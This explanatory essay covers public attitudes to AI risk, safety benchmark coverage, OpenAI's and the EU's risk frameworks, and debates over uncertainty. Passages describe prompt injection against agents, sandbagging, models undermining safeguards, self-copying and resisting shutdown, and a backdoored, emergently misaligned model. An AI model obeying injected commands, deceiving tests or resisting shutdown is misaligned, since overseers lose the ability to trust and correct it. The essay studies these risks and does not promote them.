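In *Adopting AI* (2023), Michael Horowitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in American surveys from 2018 and 2020, before chatbots were common. The surveys covered autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. People with more knowledge and experience of AI were more likely to support all of these except the weapons. But people were less willing to accept automation in their own lives, especially of tasks they were used to doing themselves.

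These comparisons can't show that using AI calms people, because calm people may be more willing to try it, as with nanotechnology. Some people also worry more about hazards in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted about 5,000 Americans by their answers to nine questions about AI. The groups most alarmed about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other traffic hazards were worse problems where they lived, a difference that chatbot use is unlikely to explain.

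People also move between the groups. In the Annenberg surveys, the gap in worry between non-users and heavy users grew from 12 points in early 2026 to 25 points by the summer, while the share of non-users rose from 16 to 21 percent. If some people became disillusioned and stopped using AI, their move would have made non-users look more worried and the remaining users calmer, even if experience had reassured no one.

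The gap between heavy users and non-users also depends heavily on the subject. Among heavy users, 31 percent expected harm to education, compared with 49 percent of non-users. On jobs the figures were 57 and 58 percent, and on privacy 69 and 68. A student can see whether a chatbot's explanation helped, but not where the conversation is stored or who loses work because of the chatbot.

Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. The researchers hoped to catch the start of the kind of panic Orben described. The share who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 percent, but opinion did not become more negative overall. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better),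 the average was 3.58 in the first round, dipped to 3.32 in the spring and was 3.59 in the last round. The researchers also tracked changes within individuals and found a slight shift towards more positive views.

They also collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT. For each person, they multiplied how often the person read each outlet by the number and tone of its recent articles, then added up the results. People who saw more coverage heard of ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of the coverage had no measurable effect on their opinion of it.

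The panel was not a random sample, and it shrank from 1,212 people to 750. The tone of the news also stayed fairly steady, so the study can't show how a panic in the press would affect worry. American concern jumped at about the same time, but Pew asked about AI in general, while the Dutch researchers asked about one chatbot.

The Annenberg surveys also include a panel of 1,241 people who answered both times. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points in four months, well within the margin of error. People reported using AI less in the second survey, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of growing familiarity.

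*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, makes the third kind of comparison, between whole countries. People in emerging economies used AI more than people in richer countries and also trusted it more. But in the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become more worried and less trusting as use spread. The difference between countries therefore doesn't show that use builds trust.

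### The Harvard talk

People can also become familiar with the arguments about AI's dangers, which is different from being used to the technology. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of asking the audience, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

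Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 were the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median could not have risen by less. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
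|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who already knew the arguments changed their view of the risk less after the talk, perhaps because they had long since taken the arguments into account. Before the talk, how high people rated the risk was not significantly linked to how much they had heard about the subject. Both findings are what one would expect if newcomers were learning something, and neither suggests that people stop worrying once they have heard the arguments many times.

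The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. In 2023, AI researchers who answered a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median of 5 percent. About half of the roughly 180 people who came did not complete both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. The second survey took place the same evening, so it could not show whether the change lasted.

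### Why worry might keep growing

AI may be changing faster than people can get used to it. People who live near an incinerator smell much the same smoke every day, but AI keeps changing. The chatbots of 2023 mostly wrote text, while the agents of 2026 can spend hours writing software or running errands online. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. If the pace of change explains why worry has persisted, worry should have faded for uses of AI that have hardly changed in years, such as spam filters, and stayed high for new ones.

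Dread may also keep people worried about AI, since familiarity may not reduce it. Rafe and colleagues describe AI as typically new and hard to control. Psychologists could ask the same people to rate AI every year on the nine scales from 1978. If the pace of change is keeping people worried, AI should continue to seem new and poorly understood. If dread is the cause, AI should seem better understood each year but just as frightening, or more so.

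News events should produce sudden changes in worry. Annenberg interviewed half of its summer sample in June and the other half in July, and pollsters could use that kind of design to compare people questioned just before and just after a major incident. The autumn 2026 polls need particular care because, as *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes, even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the time. A poll taken then may partly measure reactions to the headlines, and pollsters would need to repeat it in a quieter month to find out.

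People may also be reacting to harms they expect from AI. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. It rose by 12 points among people under 30, 8 points at ages 30 to 49, 5 points among those 65 and over, and 3 points at ages 50 to 64. General concern about AI followed the same order over those two years, rising 16 points among people under 30 and 4 points at ages 30 to 49, staying the same among those 65 and over, and falling 9 points at ages 50 to 64. Four age groups are weak evidence of a link, and a gloomier mood among the young could have produced both results. A panel that recorded people's occupations would be better evidence, because it could show whether worry rises first in the occupations that are losing jobs.

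Some of the worry may be about who runs the government. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent. The share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. If the parties swapped places again after another change of president, that would be strong evidence that this particular worry has little to do with familiarity.

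### Driving, medicine and data centres

Worry about particular uses of AI could fade while general worry grew, and there are some signs of this. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. But these questions were about skill, and a truck driver who thinks AI drives as well as a person might worry about it more for that reason.

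Medicine is a better test because Pew asked about harm. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 37 percent of Americans expected AI to make patients' health better and 36 percent expected it to make patients' health worse, largely unchanged since 2022. General concern about AI rose by 14 points over the same period, so people seem to judge this use separately. Young people were again the exception, as the share of those under 30 who expected worse health rose from 29 to 45 percent, while people aged 65 and over became more hopeful.

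Other specific worries have grown. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points in four months, although the same people's expectations for AI as a whole hardly changed. Polls about jobs have had conflicting results. YouGov found that fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their industry than had in March 2025. Quinnipiac found that the share of workers worried about AI making their job obsolete fell from 24 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2025, then rose to 30 percent in 2026.

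The claim that worry about AI fades with familiarity holds for a few uses at most. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes to AI depend heavily on how it is used. People tend to support AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis, and to distrust it when it replaces human judgment or threatens their rights. A pollster who asks only about "AI" can't tell whether someone's opinion has changed or whether they are now thinking of a different use.

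### Getting used to what agents do wrong

The people who build AI may have become used to its faults, much as NASA's engineers became used to damaged O-rings. Opinion polls offer almost no evidence on this. In one YouGov survey, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, about the same as among all Americans (41 percent). But the question wasn't specifically about AI, and probably few of those people had built AI agents.

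Familiarity may have reduced worry about prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in web pages or emails and an AI agent mistakes them for instructions from its user. Developers have known about this weakness since 2022, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Companies have nevertheless given agents access to people's email and files. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, also published in December 2025, that companies were mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security, and were trusting agents with more as a result.

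A company may release an agent with a known weakness because it has weighed the weakness against the benefits and limited what the agent can do, rather than because it has grown used to the danger. OpenAI, for example, had known about calculator hacking since GPT-5.1, and it still turned up in GPT-5.4, but it can be sensible to leave a minor fault in place while fixing worse ones. It would be more worrying if a company set a written limit on the rate of some failure, exceeded it, and then raised the limit without learning anything new about the harm. Outsiders could check for this if companies published dated limits along with their test results.

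*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. The increase suggests habituation, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them had probably switched from approving every step to watching for trouble.

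An employer could test whether experienced users have become careless by planting harmless errors in an agent's work and counting how many of them new and experienced users catch. If experienced users check less but catch as many, they have learned where to look. A user's record of success with an agent is weaker evidence of safety than it may feel. By the rule of three, someone who has watched an agent take 300 actions without harm can be confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are harmful, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a day.

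## What appears when AI risks are sorted this way

Most published tests of AI models can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for, just as an employer who plants errors in an agent's work learns only about the kinds of error planted. A safety benchmark is a fixed, repeatable test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully, such as a list of dangerous requests that a model should refuse. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix and concluded that 170, or 81 percent, tested known knowns.

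### 210 benchmarks in four cells

The researchers searched machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, and a library of preprints, for papers that mentioned both "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. They coded each benchmark by awareness (whether people in the field are conscious of the risk) and understanding (whether anyone has studied the failure or verified that it happens).

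| Cell | Coding rule | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Aware and understood. Researchers have documented the failure and have an established way to test for it. | 170 | ToxiGen uses established prompts to measure toxic statements. |
| Known unknown | Aware but not understood. People expect this kind of failure but don't know what form it will take. | 33 | JADE generates new attacks on a model's refusals. |
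| Unknown known | Understood, but safety testers are not aware of it. Researchers in other fields have documented it. | 5 | CARNOVEL tests whether self-driving models cope with scenes unlike those in their training data. |
| Unknown unknown | Neither aware nor understood. Nothing had suggested the behaviour. | 2 | LLMArena makes several models play games with one another. |

CARNOVEL tests for a problem called distribution shift. A model that drives well on the roads in its training data may drive badly at a kind of roundabout it has never encountered. Machine learning researchers have studied this for years, mostly as a loss of performance, and Yu and colleagues argue that safety testers should treat it as a hazard. It is probably the easiest to close of the gaps they found, because those researchers already have the knowledge.

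Some of their other findings don't depend on the matrix. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with a clear statement of the risks they left out. For 143, the whole test was a single question and answer with no context, although people often use AI in long conversations. Most benchmarks reduced safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

Some of the imbalance arises because the search covered only papers that used the word "benchmark", and benchmarks are fixed tests almost by definition. People who look for unfamiliar failures often call their work red-teaming, auditing or monitoring, and the search would have missed it unless they also mentioned a benchmark. The 81 percent figure therefore describes benchmarks and is weak evidence of how the whole field spends its time. A company that relied mainly on benchmarks would still have the gap.

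### Testing for what nobody has thought of

A benchmark probably cannot test an unknown unknown, because whoever writes the benchmark has to decide what counts as a failure. The two benchmarks in the fourth cell can be there only because they once led to a surprise or might lead to one.

The first is a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who had a language model write 154 sets of test questions. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, and that training on human preferences made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. Yu and colleagues count these as unanticipated behaviours, but the study seems closer to answering a known unknown. Theorists had argued since 2008 that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, and the researchers had to name a behaviour before a model could write questions about it. The surprise was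 how the behaviours changed with model size and training. The questions are now a fixed set, so anyone who runs them today is testing for familiar behaviours.

LLMArena is a better candidate for revealing unknown unknowns. Its models play seven games, including poker and an auction, and nobody scripts how they interact, so something unforeseen could happen. But the score measures only how well each model plays, so somebody would have to read through the games and recognise that a model had done something strange. That kind of recognition failed with the GPT-4o update, which testers thought felt slightly off.

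The counts also depend on the coders. Two of the researchers practised on ten benchmarks and compared their answers. The team then divided up the rest, and a second person checked each code and discussed any disagreement with the first coder. The team doesn't report how often the first and second coders agreed, and it describes its counts as indicative trends.

Some of the codes are hard to reconcile. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both measure how often attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests. Yu and colleagues put HarmBench among the known unknowns and JailbreakBench among the known knowns, even though they record that HarmBench uses fixed data and JailbreakBench does not. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test agents against prompt injection, are also in different cells.

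The main result would hold even if many benchmarks were misclassified. If one in five of the known knowns belonged with the known unknowns, 136 would remain, which is still 65 percent. Known knowns would lose their majority only if at least 65 benchmarks were moved. The smallest cells are much more sensitive to reclassification. Moving the Perez study alone would halve the number of unknown unknowns, so the 1 percent figure shows that very few benchmarks are designed to find surprises, but it is not a precise estimate.

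It is also generous to call many of the 170 "known knowns". A benchmark can measure how often a model fails on its own questions without showing how much harm follows. Yu and colleagues show this with a rough calculation about copyright. In HarmBench, 0.6 percent of attacks that asked for copyrighted material succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. The calculation assumes that a small company's users send this model 3.65 million queries a year.

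1. If 1 percent of the queries are attacks of this kind, there are 36,500 a year.
2. The model gives way to 0.6 percent of them, which makes 219 failures.
3. If 0.2 percent of failures lead to a lawsuit, the company faces 0.44 cases a year.
4. At $31,591 a case, the expected cost is about $13,800 a year, which the researchers round to $10,000.

The first step uses the failure rate for all attempts to get round a model's rules, because nobody has a figure for attempts involving copyright. Court awards in the data mostly fell between about $345 and $2.9 million, and $31,591 is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost should use the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards would make much higher. So the failure rate may be a known known, but the risk to the company could easily be ten times the estimate.

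### Lists of risks

Benchmark developers usually start from a list of risks, and these lists differ considerably. AIR-Bench 2024, one of the 170, takes its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. It compares three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the best covers 71 percent of the categories.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that combines many such lists. It began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 frameworks, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The 31 later frameworks added an average of about 31 risks each, compared with 18 for the original 43.

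The same risk can appear many times in the repository if several frameworks describe it, so the growth in entries doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are discovering new risks faster than before. The number of categories is a better guide, and it rose by only one while the repository added nearly 950 entries. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains in December 2024, and its *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists 24. The new one covers risks from several AI systems interacting, according to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

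Overlap between risk frameworks doesn't show that few kinds of risk remain unseen. People who write frameworks read one another's, so their lists are not independent. The categories are also broad. Almost any surprising failure could fit under "Lack of capability or robustness" without requiring a new category.

No single framework covers close to the whole list. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported in 2024 that even the most thorough one missed about 30 percent of the risks identified across all the frameworks. The average framework in the first version covered only about eight of the 23 subdomains, or 34 percent. Some have good reasons to be narrow, since a guide to bias in hiring doesn't need to cover bioweapons. But a company that uses one framework as its checklist will probably miss risks that other people have already published. For the field these are unknown knowns,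 and the remedy is to read more frameworks. Reading won't reveal risks that nobody has written about, and the 34 percent figure doesn't account for them either, because it measures coverage only against what is already on the lists.

Developers' own documents leave out a different set of risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied the "model cards" that developers use to describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the standard template in place. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 37,401 mentions of risk, many of them repeats, from the remaining risk sections. They compared these with 967 risks then in the MIT repository and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

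| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 percent) and about technical failures and limitations (37 percent). These problems made up about half of the recorded incidents. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 percent of incidents, including one in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. In the card for one text-to-video model, developers warned that it "outputs realistic faces" but did not explain what someone might do with them.

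The comparison is rough. Newspapers report a dramatic fraud more readily than a slow loss of jobs, so the low share of social and economic incidents doesn't show that researchers worry too much about such risks. Many incidents presumably involved commercial products that have no card on Hugging Face. GPT-4o also made labelling mistakes. It agreed with human coders on 83 percent of the risks in the MIT repository, but the gap between 4 and 22 percent is probably too large for such mistakes to explain.

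In 2024, deepfake fraud was an unknown known for the AI field rather than an unknown unknown. It was in the newspapers and on researchers' lists of risks, but most developers didn't use that knowledge when they described their models. An individual developer may never have thought of it, but could have learned about it from the incident database in an afternoon.

### One company's rules

A company that promises to control dangerous capabilities has to decide what to do about dangers it can't yet identify. OpenAI has changed its approach since it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In that version, OpenAI (2023) promised to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and made the search for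 "unknown unknowns" one of the framework's five main elements. Its Preparedness team had to watch for new categories of risk, argue for adding them and report every month to the company's leaders and board.

OpenAI ran a prize challenge as part of this work, offering $25,000 in credits to each of ten winners. Hundreds of people entered, and the company judged their ideas on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the possible damage. The winning ideas included using AI to set off a financial crisis in an important country, tamper with patients' medication or crash planes by interfering with their radio frequencies.

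OpenAI said the challenge had helped it find new types of risk, but didn't say what it changed as a result. About 70 percent of entrants emphasised persuasion, which the announcement of the challenge had already listed as a danger. The announcement also asked specifically about catastrophic misuse, so people thought about what a malicious person could do. None of the winning ideas OpenAI published was about a model that begins to behave badly without anyone intending it. A search of this kind is good at collecting what outsiders already suspect, so it helps mostly with unknown knowns.

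The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to that capability.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
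4. **Net new:** people could not do the same thing, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

Three areas passed: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. An unknown unknown cannot meet the first condition, because nobody can trace the causal pathway of a danger they have never thought of.

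There is a good case for this focus. Tracking a risk commits OpenAI to test for it, set thresholds and have safeguards ready before releasing a model that crosses one. At the highest threshold, it must stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nobody can set a threshold for a capability they can't describe. If the company promised to stop for "anything unforeseen", its managers could invoke the promise whenever they liked, or never, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had broken it.

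One of the tracked areas, AI self-improvement, offers some protection against unforeseen risks. OpenAI warns that much faster AI research could create new risks sooner than its present oversight could identify them. OpenAI can measure the speed of research, so the threshold for self-improving AI serves as a warning of dangers it can't list.

These conditions give weaker protection against hazards that are hard to measure, however severe they are. Under them, nobody could have tracked the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer until 1974, when chemists worked out the pathway, and by then the chemicals had been in use for more than forty years. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list in 2025. It pointed out that anyone building a bomb faces large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, but it also said that it couldn't fully study the subject outside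 a classified setting. The second reason concerns OpenAI's ability to measure the danger rather than the size of the danger.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's list, about a year after most entrants in its challenge had emphasised that danger. It argued that persuasion called for solutions across society and didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would keep studying the problem and investigating misuse.

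OpenAI created a middle tier of "research categories" for dangers that don't yet meet the conditions. One is sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in a safety test than in real use. Others cover models that undermine their safeguards, or that copy themselves and resist shutdown. These are clear known unknowns, because the company can name them but admits that it needs better threat models or tests.

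The wider search is less explicit in the 2025 version. OpenAI still promises a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and outside experts, and a review of the framework at least once a year. But no team is responsible for looking for unknown unknowns any more, and the phrase no longer appears. The change log lists twelve items, including the lower priority the company is giving to safety drills, but not the end of the work on unknown unknowns.

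By 2026, after dropping the phrase, OpenAI was simulating the release of new models and using an automated audit to look for unfamiliar misbehaviour, a more serious search than a prize challenge. But the 2025 framework doesn't require this search, so OpenAI could end it without breaking any promise in that document.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for severity, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The last of these restores persuasion as a category under another name. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use a released model rather than test for manipulation before release.

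This document covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", which by definition excludes unknown unknowns. But OpenAI promises to watch for safety incidents, using automated monitoring and reports from staff, users and the press, and to reassess the framework at least every twelve months. Those measures could detect an unforeseen risk, though in many cases only after it had begun to do harm.

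### The European Code

The EU's rules cover more than the four areas. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and gives companies two ways to identify "systemic" risks (large-scale risks to the public).

The company must always assess four specified risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's document. It must also draw up a wider list of what could go wrong with its model, considering public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to use information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses to do this, and then decide which of the listed risks are systemic. A risk can be put on this list before anyone has found a way to measure it, whereas the 2025 conditions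 would keep such a risk off OpenAI's tracked list.

A company could satisfy the second duty by copying headings from the MIT repository, which would uncover many unknown knowns but no unknown unknowns. The Code's rules on testing go further, requiring companies to include open-ended tests of their models to look for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. But even these tests have to help assess a systemic risk that the company has already identified. A tester exploring cyberattacks might find something unrelated, but the Code doesn't require anyone to look for it.

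Outsiders cannot easily tell what the wider duty has achieved. OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code lists no systemic risk beyond the four. The company may have looked and found nothing else that qualified, or it may have left a longer list out of the summary. Publishing the risks it considered and rejected, with reasons, would show which explanation is right and help other developers.

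### Insecure code

The behaviour that Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) was on hardly anyone's list. They had come across it by accident. Their main experiment was simple:

1. They took GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.
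2. They asked the retrained model about things that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
3. They had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were hostile to people or harmful.

On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, admiration for Nazi leaders and dangerous advice to a bored user. On a wider set of questions, which the researchers had fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6 percent.

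Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on insecure code also didn't have it when the user had requested the code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The model may have learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly harm a user. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

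Before publishing, the researchers checked whether their colleagues would have predicted these results. They gave other AI researchers a long list of possible experimental results, mixing the real ones with plausible made-up ones, and asked how surprising each would be. This protected the ratings unusually well against hindsight bias. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

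The survey can't show whether those researchers had been unaware of the possibility or had considered it and thought it unlikely, because the list suggested it to them. Asking them an open question first, such as what else might change in a model trained on insecure code, and showing them the list afterwards could have distinguished the two cases.

Which cell a risk falls in depends on how it is worded, as with Castle Bravo. "Further training can weaken a model's safeguards" was a known known by late 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples could make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and that even ordinary training data could weaken its refusals. Yu and colleagues, however, code that study as a known unknown. "Training a model to write insecure code will make it want to enslave humanity" was an unknown unknown for nearly everyone. The finding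 belongs in that cell, as both the survey and the accidental discovery indicate.

Publication made the effect a known known and its cause a known unknown. By June 2025, researchers at OpenAI had traced the effect partly to patterns inside the model that resemble a toxic character. They had also found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign it.

After Qi's results, anyone could have asked whether narrow training could change behaviour in unrelated areas. That question would have been useful to a developer who lets customers retrain its models, even if the developer did not foresee the remarks about Nazis. Some existing benchmarks would have helped answer it. The retrained model did worse than the original on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and has nothing to do with computer security. But it still refused most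 of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test of refusals, so a developer who ran only that test might have released it. Both tests are among the 170 that Yu and colleagues filed under known knowns.

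## What unknown unknowns imply about caution with AI

A developer that knows its tests will miss something still has to decide whether to release the model. Some writers argue that nobody can foresee what AI will do, so predictions of disaster deserve little weight and development should go ahead. Others see the same ignorance as a reason to slow down.

### Cowen and Alexander

The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument for going ahead in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

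1. AI is a radical technological change, like fire, fossil fuels or the printing press.
2. Nobody foresaw the longer-term effects of those, and nobody can foresee AI's.
3. Every specific scenario, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely, and the right attitude is "radical agnosticism".
4. People who keep arguing about the future grow too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the way a society holds together.
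5. The stability that Americans are used to is ending anyway, so they can't avoid radical uncertainty by turning AI down.
6. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other threats to humanity, and if America waits, China may set the terms.
7. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen also supports research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

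The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33 percent, but he thought the reasoning would be bad even if AI turned out wonderfully. He looked for a stronger version of the argument and tested three candidates on an imaginary case in which an alien starship 100 miles long approaches Earth.

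Perhaps Cowen meant that things hardly ever kill humanity, so the estimate should stay very low until somebody produces strong evidence. But there is no record of past starships, and for AI the record depends on which past events we compare it to. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which has killed everyone. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which died out each time.

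Extinction doesn't have a 1 percent chance just because it is one of a hundred possible outcomes, since the outcomes aren't equally likely. If they were, anyone could lower the estimated danger as far as they liked by inventing more harmless stories, such as that the aliens are missionaries, scientists or long dead. Cowen may well be right that every specific scenario is improbable, but their probabilities add up. If there are 100 scenarios with a 1 percent chance each, and 30 end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 30 percent.

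The last possibility was that a risk counts as zero until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compared this with the early weeks of COVID-19, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule, which is to give a statement a 50 percent chance under total uncertainty, has a similar weakness to counting scenarios. A person who knows nothing would put the chance of extinction at 50 percent if the options were "extinction or not", but at a third if they were "extinction, hardship or prosperity". Alexander didn't arrive at 33 percent this way, and he used the rule mainly to show that anyone with a lower figure needs reasons for it.

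Alexander fairly criticizes Cowen for moving from unpredictability to calling extinction a "distant possibility", but he leaves out much of Cowen's argument. Cowen expected great upheaval, with the good considerably outweighing the bad, and never wrote that AI would be fine. He argued for going ahead largely on the grounds that stability is ending anyway and that China won't wait. Alexander didn't answer those claims. Their weakness is that they are forecasts too. Cowen allows that people can predict the short term, imperfectly, and that may include what China does over the next few years. But a consistent agnostic should doubt the judgment that good will outweigh bad in the long run as much as a prediction of extinction.

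A blog post of the same week, *AI risks* (2023), gave a different reason for calm. It separates things that hurt people unprompted, such as hippos and asteroids, from things that do so only when people use them badly, such as knives and grand pianos. It puts AI in the second group because computers had become vastly cleverer without ever objecting to being switched off. This argument rests on evidence, so Alexander's fallacy doesn't apply, but the evidence was already mixed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had tested models whose answers expressed a wish to avoid shutdown, though expressing that wish is a long way from acting on it.

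Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias replies that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. *Betting on AI risk* records another common answer, that the disaster is an unknown unknown and markets can't price those. This misuses the term, since anyone who refuses to bet on extinction has already thought of it. A simpler answer is that nobody would be alive to collect. But people who expected to die soon could still save less and borrow more. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if people had been doing this, real interest rates would have been higher than they were. That is evidence about what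 investors expected, but investors can be unaware of the same hazards as everyone else.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) accepts that progress in AI's abilities will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, including just below human ability.

### Whether unknown benefits cancel unknown harms

A more careful argument for going ahead with AI is that it will do good as well as harm in ways nobody has imagined. If there is no reason to expect more of one than the other, the unforeseen effects cancel out, and people should decide based on the effects they can foresee.

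In daily life, people ignore unforeseeable effects when they have no reason to expect good ones more than bad ones. For example, holding a door for a stranger might delay them just enough to cause or prevent a traffic accident, but people don't stay at home because of that possibility. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves called such cases simple cluelessness. She contrasted them with complex cluelessness, where people have real reasons pointing both ways and no good method of weighing them. AI seems to belong in the second category, since it may speed up both medicine and the making of weapons, and those effects may not be equal.

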